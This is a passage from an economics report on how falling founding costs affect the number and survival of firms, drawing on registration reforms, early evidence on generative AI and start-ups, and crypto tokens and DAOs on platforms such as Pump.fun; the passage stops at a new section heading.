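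In 2014 Denmark introduced a type of company that needed only one krone of capital, to prevent a boom in Danish branches of foreign companies, according to the law journal article *Den grimme ælling, der aldrig blev en svane* (2019). By 2016 it accounted for 18 percent of new companies. CPH Post's *Denmark truly a land of entrepreneurs* (2017) reported that about 2 percent had gone bankrupt since 2014, the same share as among ordinary private companies. This is weak evidence of durability, since many of the companies were only months old and an owner can dissolve an empty company without a bankruptcy. Denmark stopped allowing new one-krone companies in April 2019. In February 2025 it cut the capital requirement for ordinary private companies from 40,000 to 20,000 kroner, according to Plesner's *Reduction Of Capital Requirement For Private Limited Companies Has Come Into Effect* (2025), so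 no firm founded under the lower requirement was two years old by late 2026.

### Paying informal firms to register

In *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2013) tested whether informal firms would register if someone else bore the cost, making different offers to randomly chosen firms. Explaining the procedure and refunding the fee did not increase registration. About a fifth of firms registered when offered a payment worth half a month's to a month's profit, and about half did when offered two months' profit. In later surveys, the firms that had registered had higher average profits, but mostly because a few had grown fast.

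In Bangladesh, De Giorgi and Rahman (2013, *SME's registration*) gave business owners information about a new, simpler registration procedure, but no payment. Owners learned about the procedure but did not register more often. In Benin, Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2018, *Does inducing informal firms to formalize make sense?*) found that few firms registered when they only received information. Adding training and help with bank accounts and taxes raised the share that registered by about 16 percentage points, but the cost probably exceeded the benefits.

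The fee was evidently not the reason these businesses stayed unregistered. Every firm in the experiments already existed and had customers. The experiments measured whether these firms chose to register, so they add little evidence about how many businesses people start or how long those businesses last.

### Insuring founders against failure

Before a reform in the early 2000s, unemployed people in France who started a business risked losing their remaining benefits. Afterwards, they could return to those benefits if the business failed, and could use them to top up low earnings in the meantime. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) found that firm creation rose significantly. The new firms started out smaller than earlier ones, but they survived as often, grew as fast and were as productive.

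This differs from Portugal because a fee and a risk deter different people. Cutting a fee by €1,640 changes the decision only of people whose expected gain from founding was within €1,640 of zero, who by definition have the weakest prospects. A risk also deters people with good prospects. Suppose an unemployed engineer has a 70 percent chance of earning €30,000 more from a business than from a job, and a 30 percent chance of losing €15,000 in benefits. The expected gain is €16,500, far more than the fee, but an engineer with rent to pay and no savings might still refuse the gamble.

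Insurance could also have attracted worse founders, since it is worth most to those most likely to fail. A payment of €2,000 on closure is worth €1,200 on average to a founder with a 60 percent chance of closing, but €600 to one with a 30 percent chance. In Branstetter and colleagues' model, where founders consider only average payoffs, insurance would draw in weaker founders than a fee cut of the same total cost. But the French firms survived as well as before, which suggests that fear of loss had been keeping out capable people too.

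The same reasoning may explain why Norway's results look more like France's than Portugal's. The owner of a limited company can normally lose only the money put into it, so when Norway cut the required capital from $17,000 to $5,000, founders could also risk less. The 2024 draft took the doubling as a sign that founders had been short of money, but Bacher and colleagues later found no evidence for this.

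The French reform also offers evidence of competition between firms, since jobs in the new firms displaced jobs in existing ones almost one for one, although the new jobs were more productive. Branstetter and colleagues detected no fall in employment at established firms in Portugal, where the reform added few firms.

### From weeks to seconds

The three registration and capital reforms with usable estimates differ in how much each founder saved.

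| Reform | What each founder saved | New firms | Survival of new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico (Kaplan and colleagues) | About 28 days | 5% more, for 15 months | Exit rate 20% lower |
| Portugal (Branstetter and colleagues) | Up to 78 days and about €1,640 | 17% more, still rising or steady at the end of the data | 3 to 4 points lower after two years |
| Norway (Bacher and colleagues) | $12,000 less to tie up | About twice as many | Unchanged |

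Entry rose more in the countries where founders saved more money or had to put up less. Three countries with different records can't establish a rule, but their ranking is consistent with the finding on British incorporations that money mattered and waiting time did not.

These effects are all far smaller than the hundredfold rise in the founding rate assumed in the earlier density example. If Portugal's 17 percent were a rise in κ, the part of the founding formula that covers costs and laws, a population of 500 firms would grow to about 580, assuming mortality stayed the same. Under the same assumptions, Norway's doubling would take it to about 830.

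Someone founding one firm responds to the absolute amount saved, and little is left to save. Portugal's reform saved that founder about €1,640, so removing the remaining €360 would save less than a quarter as much. In the worked example, removing it would lower the profit that the weakest founder expects by €254, whereas the original reform lowered it by €1,127. Cutting registration from two days to two seconds would save two days, whereas Mexico's founders had already saved 28 with little lasting effect. In a 2002 survey, 49 percent of Mexican small-firm owners named a lack of customers or strong competition as their main obstacle, and 1 percent named the authorities. The survey left out anyone whom the paperwork had stopped from opening, but the difference is large.

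The effects of registration reforms may still understate what AI could do, because the reforms didn't lower the cost of the founder's own time. In the Portuguese model, a founder gives up a wage, which is usually much larger than the fee. Someone who lets agents run a newsletter keeps their wage, so they might start one that earns only €1,000 a year. Many more people could found firms if they didn't have to give up a wage.

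The reforms are a poor guide to launchers, who found many firms at once. A Portuguese shopkeeper who saves €1,640 still opens one shop, so the number of people willing to run a business limits the number of foundings. Launchers are limited by their budgets, and if the price of registering a firm fell a hundredfold, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many firms. The proportional fall in price therefore matters for launchers, as would a fee rise or an identity check that an ordinary founder would hardly notice.

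## What generative AI has done to firm creation so far

The registration reforms saved founders money and waiting time, but founders still had to do all the work of starting a business themselves. Generative AI, software that writes text, code and images on request, does part of that work. Economists have treated OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. They measure how industries or places that could use the technology heavily changed after the release, compare this with the change in those that could not, and attribute the difference to AI.

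### Exposed industries in the United States

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found in *Prompted to Start* that start-up formation in US industries with high exposure to generative AI rose by 20 percent relative to those with low exposure. The gap was statistically significant from the first quarter of 2023 and then widened. To measure exposure, they scored about 19,000 work tasks by how often people brought them to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024. They combined the task scores into scores for 923 occupations, then averaged these for each industry, weighting each occupation by its share of the industry's jobs.

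The exposure scores are based on Claude usage in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so a boom in AI start-ups could itself have raised an industry's score. This is probably a small problem, because the resulting ranking of industries correlates at 0.7 to 0.8 with the rankings from two widely used exposure measures that do not depend on Claude's users.

The 20 percent gap between industries may overstate AI's effect on the total number of new firms, because some founders may have only switched industries. Suppose 100 people a month found firms in an exposed industry and 100 in an unexposed one. If AI persuades ten people in the second group to enter the first industry instead, the counts become 110 and 90, a 22 percent gap without one extra founder. National totals also give some reason for caution. Americans filed 5.08 million applications for a business tax number in 2022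 and 5.21 million in 2024, only 2.4 percent more, according to FRED's *Business Applications* (2026), a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. But applications had jumped during the pandemic, and a slow return toward older levels could have hidden a gain from AI.

A growing share of the start-ups sold new AI products, while others used AI to run an ordinary business more cheaply. In the density model, the first group has to make its kind of firm familiar, while the second joins trades that are already accepted and crowded.

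The new firms had about 25 percent fewer employees, yet Bena and colleagues also report 7 percent more employment in new firms in exposed industries. Twenty percent more firms with 25 percent fewer employees each would mean 10 percent fewer jobs, so the figures probably describe different groups of firms. The 7 percent comes from Census data on all firms in their first two years, whereas much of the evidence on start-up staffing comes from Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies that investors use.

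Marchesi and Tang also find more entry in exposed US industries, and no change in the rate at which firms dissolved, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, a project in progress at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Their data stop in the third quarter of 2023, too early to learn much about survival. In an industry with 1,000 firms that gains and loses 100 a year, a 20 percent rise in foundings adds only 15 firms in nine months. If a third of those closed immediately, the industry would lose 80 firms instead of 75, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide.

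### Neighboring districts in China

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares areas within Chinese cities. It maps more than 12 million firms that registered between 2021 and 2024 onto 166,156 cells of about five square kilometers each, and classes a cell as rich in AI skills if an organization there filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, these cells gained about five more firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. Nationally, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms.

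Small firms, meaning those with less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) of registered capital, account for the whole increase in foundings, while foundings of larger firms fell. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and a smaller share of their founders had started another firm in the previous three years. The gains were largest in retail, business services and online platforms, while foundings fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. A change in Chinese law may explain some of the shift toward small firms. Since July 2024, shareholders have had to pay in their registered capital within five years, which discourages founders from registering more than they have.

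The 6.0 percent could be too low, since it leaves out any gain in cells without AI patents, where people could also use AI. It could be too high if some founders simply registered in the technology district instead of a few streets away. The COVID recovery could also have contributed, because China dropped its strict controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release and technology districts may have recovered faster than others. Cai and colleagues' best answer is a placebo test in which they sorted the cells by patents unrelated to AI and most of the effect vanished. A recovery could therefore explain the result only if it favored districts with AI patents in particular.

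### More bets, and smaller ones

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) define a market as one industry in one state. They found that venture capitalists who had previously favored exposed markets made 7 percent more investments after ChatGPT's release, while the average first investment shrank by 12 percent. Together, these changes imply about 6 percent less money overall. The measured total did fall, but the drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Start-up formation in the exposed markets rose by 6 percent.

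They also followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021 from their founding through 2025. These firms had 11 employees on average. A start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI cut its staff by 8 percent, so a typical one, with 31 percent of its tasks exposed, would have cut about 2.5 percent. Jobs in the additional new firms roughly offset these losses, so total start-up employment in the exposed markets was nearly unchanged.

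Gupta and colleagues' estimate of 6 percent is well below Bena and colleagues' 20 percent, perhaps because the two teams counted different firms. Gupta's team drew its start-ups from Crunchbase and PitchBook, which concentrate on companies likely to seek venture capital. A one-person online shop opened with the help of AI would rarely appear in either database.

### Half a million applications a month

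Most of this research predates late 2025, when founders say Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code brought a turning point by making programming much cheaper and faster (The Irish Times, 2026, from the Financial Times). The only data for the months since then are raw counts, with no comparison group.

The most current US count is of applications for an EIN, the federal tax number. The Census Bureau separates out "high-propensity" applications, which are more likely to lead to a firm with employees. An application qualifies if, for example, it comes from a corporation, gives a date for first paying wages, or is for a restaurant. The February and June 2026 figures come from the bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) and *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). The October figures come from its November release, as reported in tradingcenter.it's *Nuove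 imprese negli Stati Uniti, domande in calo del 6% a ottobre*.

| Applications, seasonally adjusted | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 496,443 | 531,423 | 501,609 |
| High-propensity | 145,918 | 149,714 | 144,314 |
| With planned wages | 38,235 | 35,695 | 34,131 |
| From corporations | 41,552 | 43,346 | 41,137 |
| Expected to have employees within four quarters | 28,994 | 29,741 | 27,867 |

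Between February and October, applications with planned wages fell by 11 percent while the total rose by 1 percent. The Census Bureau recalculated its seasonal adjustments in November, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Nasdaq attributes the growth in applications since early 2025 almost entirely to those unlikely to lead to hiring, and says part of it may reflect tax-reporting rules. The Census Bureau's counts support the first claim. All applications averaged about 468,000 a month in 2025 and about 523,000 in the first ten months of 2026, up 12 percent. High-propensity applications, the ones likely to lead to hiring, numbered 142,697 in April 2025 and 146,782 a year later, according to YCharts' *US High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026), and 144,314 in October 2026, so they supplied perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 of the extra 55,000 a month. The published counts cannot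 be used to test the second claim, because they do not separate people who wanted a tax number for existing income from people starting something new.

Two comparisons in circulation are misleading. One is used to credit ChatGPT with raising weekly business applications above 100,000. Applications never averaged 80,000 a week in the 15 years to 2019 and have almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT's launch, but they already averaged about 104,000 in 2021, the year before it appeared. The other is between high-propensity counts for 2026 and older ones. The Census Bureau removed internet sellers from the series in January 2026, after reviewing which applications tend to become firms with employees. That change explains most of the fall in applications from corporations, from 81,014 in November 2025 (Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics*, 2025) to 41,552 in February 2026.

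### Why an application is not yet a firm

People can apply for a tax number and open a bank account with it without ever selling anything, so the Census Bureau counts a formation only when an applicant first owes payroll tax. It expects about one in 18 of October's applications to reach that point within four quarters. The average since 2005 has been about one in ten (10.2 percent), according to Finder (2026).

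The share could be falling because more founders are giving up or because more are running businesses alone. A consultant who works alone with AI agents could earn a good living for years without ever owing payroll tax, and the business would count as an application but never as a formation. The formation count therefore misses the businesses that AI makes easiest to run, while the application count includes them along with many that never operate. Neither series shows whether the extra 55,000 applications a month are abandoned ideas or working one-person firms.

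The formation figures for recent months are also projections. As of June 2026, the Census Bureau knew which applicants had become employers within four quarters only for applications filed through December 2022, and the next annual update was due in November. For later applications, it uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that each will lead to an employer. If AI has made applicants less likely to hire than similar applicants used to be, the projections could be too high for years before the Bureau could correct them with payroll records.

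Survival takes even longer to measure. In Portugal, the added firms were less likely to last two years. Firms founded in January 2025 reach that age in January 2027, and those founded in late 2026 reach it in late 2028. The Census Bureau's payroll records run about two years behind, so if that lag persists, national two-year figures for the whole 2025 cohort will not appear until about the end of 2029. Researchers could work faster with company registers or commercial databases, but a company can stay on a register long after it has stopped trading.

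### Founders using AI

People founded these firms with help from AI. Bena and colleagues matched founders to their LinkedIn profiles and found that in exposed industries they came more often from occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks. These founders generally came from companies that were adding staff and do not appear to have taken pay cuts, which suggests that they left for an opportunity rather than because of layoffs. Since 2019 the tax authority has also required each application to name a person with an individual tax number as the responsible party, so a company cannot use its own number to obtain more.

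The Irish Times describes a London start-up staffed only by its founder and his partner, each with five screens of AI agents working on complex tasks. The pace exhausted the founder, because people have to keep checking the agents' work and giving them new tasks. Other founders had an agent coordinate the building of a laboratory on a budget of about $500,000, but they chose the project and had recorded what they learned from building two earlier laboratories. As with Portugal's shops, the number of people willing to run firms that need this much attention limits how many there can be. None of the studies or counts identifies launchers who found firms by the hundred.

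### Whether software is filling up

Measured gains of 6 to 20 percent are close to the 17 percent from Portugal's registration reform and far below the hundredfold rise in the earlier density example. Crowding should appear first in software, where AI has cut costs most, but entry there is still rising. UK founders incorporated 28,100 application-software companies in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to an analysis of the companies register by the data group Beauhurst and NatWest, cited by The Irish Times. Software became the most popular sector for start-ups.

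The US picture is similar but less precise, because the Census Bureau groups software publishers with media and telecoms companies in its Information sector and puts custom programmers under Professional Services. Between February and June 2026, applications rose by 18 percent in Information and 11 percent in Professional Services, compared with 7 percent overall. High-propensity applications in Information are few, and they fell from 1,634 in September 2025 to 1,579 in January 2026, the latest month measured, according to FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications: Information* (2026). This could mean that crowding deters founders who would hire, or that software founders now need fewer employees.

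The density model can help tell a crowded market from one with room for more firms. Suppose AI permanently raises κ, the part of the founding formula that covers costs, by 40 percent in a single step, and each firm has a 10 percent chance of closing per year. With γ and α as in the earlier example, the founding rate changes as follows.

| Market | Before | Just after | Two years later | In the long run |
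|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 firms, at the founding peak | 50 a year | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| 2,040 firms, heavily crowded | 204 a year | 286 | 221 | 211 |

In the crowded market, four-fifths of the surge disappears within two years, because each new firm discourages others from entering. In the market with 500 firms, the decline would be too small to notice for a decade. A surge that lasts for years therefore suggests that the market still has room for more firms.

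By this test, the exposed US industries were not yet full in 2024, since the gap Bena and colleagues found kept widening for two years. But AI tools kept improving during those years, and a κ that rises every few months could hide a market that is filling up. The British surge is too recent to judge. If the UK count for the first half of 2027 fell well below 28,100 while the tools kept improving, that would be the first good sign of crowding in software.

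Crowding may hurt firms after they are founded rather than deter people from founding them. Vincent Huguet, who co-founded a platform for freelance engineers, told The Irish Times that AI agents are flooding potential clients with spam, so new companies will need persuasive salespeople. Joan Burkovic, who runs a French company that tracks how visible businesses are on AI platforms, said that a company can now rise very fast and fall even faster. In the density model, crowding both raises mortality and lowers the founding rate, so software could already be overcrowded while the number of new companies is still growing.

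## Crypto tokens and DAOs, founded at almost no cost

A founder who uses generative AI still has to run the business, which limits how many one person can start. A crypto token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can create a token in minutes for a few dollars, and it needs no management afterwards, so its creator doesn't face the same limit. Founders can also fill in a web form to set up a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that holds funds and votes through programs on a blockchain. Tokens and DAOs are the closest observed cases to free founding, and researchers can count them precisely because blockchains are public.

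### How Pump.fun launches a token

Pump.fun is a website that opened in January 2024 and runs on the Solana blockchain, whose currency is SOL. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, explain how it sells a new token. The platform creates a billion units, puts about 793 million on sale and holds back the other 207 million. A formula, the bonding curve, sets the price:

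x · y = 30 × 1,073 million

x is the amount of SOL, y is the number of units, and the price of one unit is x/y. The starting 30 SOL are fictitious, as are about 280 million of the 1,073 million units, so the curve has a price before anyone has put in money. A purchase raises x and lowers y, which raises the price, and a sale does the opposite.

When x reaches 115, buyers have put in 85 SOL, about $17,000 at the $200 per SOL that Marino and colleagues use. The price is then about 15 times its starting level, and the token "graduates". Pump.fun moves the 85 SOL and the 207 million reserved units to an ordinary crypto exchange, where trading continues without the fictitious amounts. Graduation shows that people put money in, much as closing a first funding round does, but it doesn't show that the token has a use or will last.

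A token is a weaker case than a firm because it has no product, staff or customers. It can't cut its costs or save for a bad quarter, so it has few of the traits that might keep a firm going. It counts as alive while people trade it, and trading can resume after months without a trade. Buyers mostly try to guess what other buyers will want. Tokens are therefore better evidence of how many organizations appear when founding is nearly free than of which firms would survive.

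### One token in 150

In September 2025, 243,123 creator addresses launched 655,770 tokens on Pump.fun, almost 22,000 a day. Of these, 4,338 (0.66 percent) graduated. The paper gives 0.63 percent, probably because one of its tables covers slightly fewer tokens (about 4,094 graduates out of 652,768). The median time to graduation was 4.4 minutes.

Most of the other tokens drew little trading. About 72 percent had fewer than 30 trades, and only 6 percent ever attracted 20 SOL from buyers. At the end of the month, all the new tokens together still held about $32 million of buyers' money, an average of $49 per token.

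Marino and colleagues estimated a token's chance of graduating from the amount of SOL on its curve, then looked for other factors that improved the prediction. A token had a 10 percent chance of graduating with 50 SOL on the curve, including the 30 fictitious ones, and a 64 percent chance with 100 SOL. The best additional predictor was speed, measured by the number of trades a token needed to reach a given amount. Tokens that got there in a few large trades graduated much more often than those that needed hundreds of small ones, even after the researchers excluded tokens with fewer than ten trades. Tokens also did better when a larger share of trades came through the website rather than from bots, and slightly better when a previously successful trader had bought in.

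Speed is a useful signal for a trader watching the curve, but a creator can't copy it into the next token because it mostly reflects how eager buyers already are.

Features that creators can copy may not predict success for long. Kamat (2026), in *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun*, fitted a model to 15 days of token launches in May 2026, using features such as starting market value and whether a token had a website or social media account. Within those 15 days, the model ranked a random graduate above a random non-graduate 86 percent of the time. In the following two weeks it did so 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

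That result is uncertain because Kamat's data miss many graduations. The collection software checked a list of the 50 newest tokens once a minute, and it counted a graduate that had left the list only if the token reappeared within 24 hours. At about 25,700 launches a day, a token stays on the list for less than three minutes, but half of the graduates in September 2025 took longer than 4.4 minutes to graduate. Kamat warns against treating the recorded graduation rate of 0.21 percent as the true rate. Labeling errors could also explain part of the model's failure.

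### Creators who launch tokens by the hundred

Some addresses launched more than 2,000 tokens in September 2025. Pump.fun pays the creator 0.3 percent of every trade before graduation, so a creator who spends $3 on a launch recovers it once people have traded $1,000 of the token. A creator can therefore profit from many tokens that last only minutes.

If some creators were better at choosing tokens, those who did well in one two-week period should also do well in the next. Marino and colleagues ranked creators with at least 50 tokens by the share of their tokens that graduated in the first two weeks of the month. The top ten had 45 graduates out of 1,115 tokens, or 4 percent. In the next two weeks, the top 100 creators launched 7,183 tokens, and about 0.5 percent graduated, compared with 0.6 percent of all tokens. The difference is small enough to be chance, so earlier success brought no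 visible advantage.

This test could easily have missed real skill. A creator who launches 50 average tokens has a 28 percent chance of at least one graduate, and one graduate out of 50 is almost enough to reach the top ten. So the list of 100 probably included many creators who had been lucky once. The leading creator had 9 graduates out of 107, far more than luck would produce, but creators can buy their own tokens to push them up the curve.

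Launchers have a harder time choosing among templates when success is rare. The earlier comparison needed only 500 firms from each template, but when 0.66 percent of tokens graduate, a launcher would need about 85,000 tokens of each design to have a 95 percent chance of picking one that is a tenth better. Even a creator who launches 2,000 tokens a month can't do that.

The curve also rewards creators for abandoning their tokens. A creator who buys the first 100 million units pays about 3.1 SOL, ignoring fees. Selling the units just before graduation brings in about 30 SOL, but selling them just after brings in less than 28, because the fictitious amounts are gone by then and the same sale pushes the price down further. The early sale also takes more than a third of the money off the curve, so the token may never graduate.

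Marino and colleagues found at least one sudden price fall, which they call a dump, in 92 percent of the 184,282 tokens with at least 30 trades. They count any single fall more than four times larger than a token's normal price movement, and new tokens' prices move so erratically that some of these falls were probably ordinary trading. The figure probably overstates deliberate dumping, though the incentive to dump is real.

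### CoinGecko's count of dead coins

The data company CoinGecko publishes the most widely used count of token deaths. Lee's *Dead Coins* covers tokens on CoinGecko's tracking site, GeckoTerminal, from July 2021 to the end of 2025.

| Year | Dead tokens (rounded) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (second half) | 2,600 | 430 |
| 2022 | 213,000 | 17,800 |
| 2023 | 245,000 | 20,400 |
| 2024 | 1.38 million | 115,000 |
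| 2025 | 11.56 million | 964,000 |

Lee counts a token as dead if people have stopped trading it, and assigns the death to the year of its last trade, although the table's heading says "Year of Launch". The article doesn't say how long a token must go untraded to count as dead. A token that stopped trading in December 2025 might be counted as dead even if trading resumed in January, so the latest figures are probably too high.

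The count leaves out tokens that nobody traded and Pump.fun tokens that never graduated. At its September 2025 pace, Pump.fun would produce about 52,000 graduates a year, less than half a percent of the 11.6 million deaths, so nearly all of those deaths must come from tokens launched elsewhere. Including Pump.fun's ungraduated tokens would add almost 8 million a year to the count.

Some of Lee's percentages don't match the totals. The article says that 53.2 percent of all tokens have failed and that the number of projects had reached nearly 20.2 million by 2025. But the yearly deaths add up to 13.4 million, which is 66 percent of 20.2 million. The 20.2 million may count only tokens launched in 2025. Adding the 3.0 million from 2024 and about 2 million from earlier years would then give 25.2 million, of which 13.4 million is 53.2 percent. Either reading implies that most tokens launched since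 2021 are already dead.

Lee also reports that 7.7 million tokens died in the last quarter of 2025, which is 57 percent of all deaths, not the 34.9 percent Lee gives.

### Deaths in a market crash

Lee links the deaths in late 2025 to a crash on October 10, when traders who had borrowed to invest lost positions worth $19 billion within 24 hours. About 430,000 tokens a month died from January to September, and about 2.6 million a month died from October to December. If the earlier pace had continued, 2025 would have had about 6.4 million fewer deaths, more than half of the year's total.

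Not all of those extra deaths came from the crash. More launches produce more deaths, and some tokens counted as dead may only be inactive. Deaths were also rising before October. From January to September, they averaged almost four times the 2024 monthly figure.

The cause matters because it determines whether the crash selected among tokens. If frightened buyers left the market altogether, good and bad tokens would have died at the same rate, leaving the mix of survivors unchanged. If they sold the weakest tokens first, the crash would have selected strongly for whatever the survivors had in common. Lee's yearly totals don't show which happened. A researcher would have to compare otherwise similar tokens, for example ones with many holders and ones with few, and check whether the gap in their death rates widened after October 10. Until someone does that, the 11.6 million deaths are evidence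 of high turnover but not of selection.

### How long DAOs last

DAOs resemble firms more than tokens do, because their members manage money and make decisions together. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó, 2025) follows one platform for creating DAOs from beginning to end. DAOstack raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018 and had ceased all activity by 2023.

Founders created 92 DAOs on the platform, and half of them had three members or fewer. Davó counted 26 as active, meaning they had at least one proposal and three voters, and merged those that belonged to the same organization, which left 23. Nine of the 23 lasted more than a year, measured from first proposal to last, and four lasted more than two years. So only about one in ten of the original 92 lasted more than a year.

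Some of the short-lived DAOs hadn't failed. The software cooperative dOrg moved to another platform, Snapshot, and continued there. BuffiDAO, with 2,830 members, was a game at a conference and had proposals in only one month. But few DAOs stayed active on other platforms either. Aragon and DAOhaus hosted about 2,400 and 3,500 DAOs in 2024, but only 64 and 105 of them, about 3 percent in each case, were active in the year to June 2024.

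Rikken, Janssen and Kwee (2023), in *The ins and outs of decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs)*, collected 1,859 DAOs and analyzed the 1,635 they could trace. Of these, 124, or 7.6 percent, had been active in the last six months of the study, which ended in March 2021. A DAO counted as active if it had a transaction, a new proposal or a change in its token holders, who have the voting rights.

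### Whether 20 token holders mark survival

Rikken and colleagues conclude that 20 token holders is a tipping point for survival. Among the DAOs that had never held a vote, none with a known number of holders had more than 20. But 650 of those 683 DAOs had five holders or fewer, and many were probably experiments that nobody meant to continue.

They therefore ran a second test on the 220 DAOs that had been most active over their lives. About 28 percent of the survivors were above the threshold of 20 holders, compared with 8 percent of the others. According to their companion study, 130 of the 220 survived, so the survival rate was about 84 percent for DAOs above the threshold and about 53 percent for the rest. Still, nearly three-quarters of the survivors had 20 holders or fewer.

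Data from DAOstack provide some independent support for the pattern. Of Davó's 23 organizations, 12 had more than 20 members, and six of those had proposals in at least 12 different months. None of the 11 smaller organizations did. The six larger organizations that fell short included BuffiDAO and a trial with almost 5,000 members, whose organizers had added people automatically.

The most likely explanation is that having more members helps a DAO survive, and surviving longer gives it more time to attract members. A DAO that depends on three people ends when they lose interest. Someone launching an AI-run firm could easily create 21 accounts to hold its tokens, which would make it look like a healthy DAO even though no committed members stood behind those accounts.

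The companion study, *Governance impacts of blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations* (Rikken, Janssen and Kwee, 2023), examined whether a DAO's rules affect its survival by measuring the activity of the same 220 DAOs twice, 6 to 18 months apart. Of the 42 that gave every member an equal vote, 31 stayed active (74 percent), compared with 95 of the 170 that weighted votes by shares or reputation (56 percent). DAOs that offered members no financial or other reward also survived more often than those whose members could profit from a rising token price (71 percent compared with 55 percent).

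Each rule accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in later activity, even though these differences look large. Four of the 24 statistical tests that Rikken and colleagues ran passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and about one would have passed by chance. A DAO's purpose could also explain part of the result, since people may choose equal votes for clubs and charities that cost little to keep going.

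### Copied designs

Copied designs have spread through both populations. Before 2018, founders had to write code to create a DAO. Then Aragon offered ready-made templates, and foundings jumped in the last quarter of 2018. They jumped again a year later, when DAOhaus opened with a template called Moloch. Of the 1,635 DAOs that Rikken and colleagues analyzed, 1,497 were created through Aragon and only eight had their own code.

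Only 6 percent of the DAOs built on Aragon, the most copied design, were active in the last six months of the study, compared with 25 percent of the 84 Moloch DAOs and seven of the eight with their own code. Aragon spread because it was easy to use, which also attracted people who only wanted to try it out. A template can therefore become common through many foundings even if few of its copies last.

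By 2021, DAOhaus had overtaken Aragon as the main platform for new DAOs. Selection among templates would produce this shift if founders preferred the design that lasted longer. But founders may have switched for other reasons, and DAOhaus's Moloch DAOs were newer than Aragon's when Rikken and colleagues compared them, so fewer had had time to become inactive.

Tokens show the same pattern more clearly. Every Pump.fun token runs on the same program, which prevents some kinds of fraud by stopping creators from blocking sales or withdrawing the pooled money. In *The Memecoin Phenomenon*, Mancino (2025) found that Pump.fun produced up to 71.1 percent of new Solana tokens on a single day in late 2024, less than a year after it opened. Fewer than 2 percent of its tokens graduated. The design spread because it made launching easy and could pay creators whether or not their tokens survived.

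### Whether crowding slowed founding

None of these studies estimates the density model, so their counts only roughly indicate whether crowding slowed founding. The longest series for a single platform comes from Pump.fun.

| Period | New tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2024 | About 10,000 | Mancino |
| Busiest day, October to December 2024 | 69,046 | Mancino |
| September 2025 | About 21,900 | Marino and colleagues |
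| May 12 to June 10, 2026 | About 25,700 | Kamat |

The 2026 figure comes from 749,816 tokens and may be too low, because the list of 50 would miss launches in any minute that had more than 50. The researchers used different methods, so the rise since September 2025 may not be real. Still, there is no sign that the millions of tokens already on the platform stopped creators from launching more.

This is consistent with the model, because dead tokens don't compete with new ones. If a typical token attracts buyers for an hour, only about 1,070 tokens compete at any moment, even with 25,700 launches a day. This resembles the case in which founding and mortality rise together and density hardly changes.

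Crowding may instead affect how many tokens succeed. Buyers have limited money, and a creator who risks only a few dollars has little reason to stop when most tokens fail. The graduation rate was just under 2 percent on its best day in late 2024 and averaged 0.66 percent in September 2025. A decline would fit growing competition for buyers, but a daily peak and a monthly average aren't directly comparable, and the platform changed its graduation rules in between. Kamat withdrew an earlier claim of a threefold fall because the collected data couldn't support it.

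CoinGecko's figures show even faster growth. On any reading of the 20.2 million figure, far more tokens appeared in 2025 than in 2024, when 3.0 million did. Part of this growth could come from GeckoTerminal tracking more of the market.

Whether growth in the number of DAOs has slowed or sped up depends on what counts as a DAO. Rikken and colleagues found 9,845 by mid-2022. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives more than 13,000 for 2024, which would suggest that growth had slowed. Davó cites 68,000 on Snapshot alone, which would suggest that it had sped up. Snapshot charges no transaction fees for voting, but it doesn't carry out the result automatically, so Rikken and colleagues would not call the organizations using it DAOs.

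### Whether fraud damaged acceptance

The standard model assumes that even dishonest organizations make their kind more accepted, and tokens should be a hard test of that assumption. Three of Marino's co-authors earlier classified about 88 percent of the tokens launched on the exchange Uniswap v2 in late 2024 as manipulation schemes. Even so, creators launched tokens on Pump.fun at least as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

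The founding rate doesn't measure buyers' trust, however, because creators can profit from fraud and may keep launching tokens while trust collapses. Trading is a better measure. In September 2025 people still made 2 to 5 million trades a day on the platform, although the value of trading fell in the second half of the month. Their odds were poor, since a trader who bought every token when its curve reached 50 SOL, sold the ones that graduated and lost everything on the rest would have lost about 47 percent on average.

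DAOs also recovered from an early disaster. The first large one, TheDAO, raised $150 million in a month in 2016 and then lost $50 million to a hacker who exploited an error in its code. Developers responded by building platforms with tested, reusable code, and the number of DAOs grew quickly from 2018. The hack may have helped these templates spread, because it gave founders a reason to avoid writing their own code.

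Neither case is much evidence of how customers would react to fraud by AI-run firms. Many people buy tokens as a gamble and expect most of them to fail, whereas a shop's customers expect to receive what they paid for.

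## Whether many short-lived firms would beat a few durable ones

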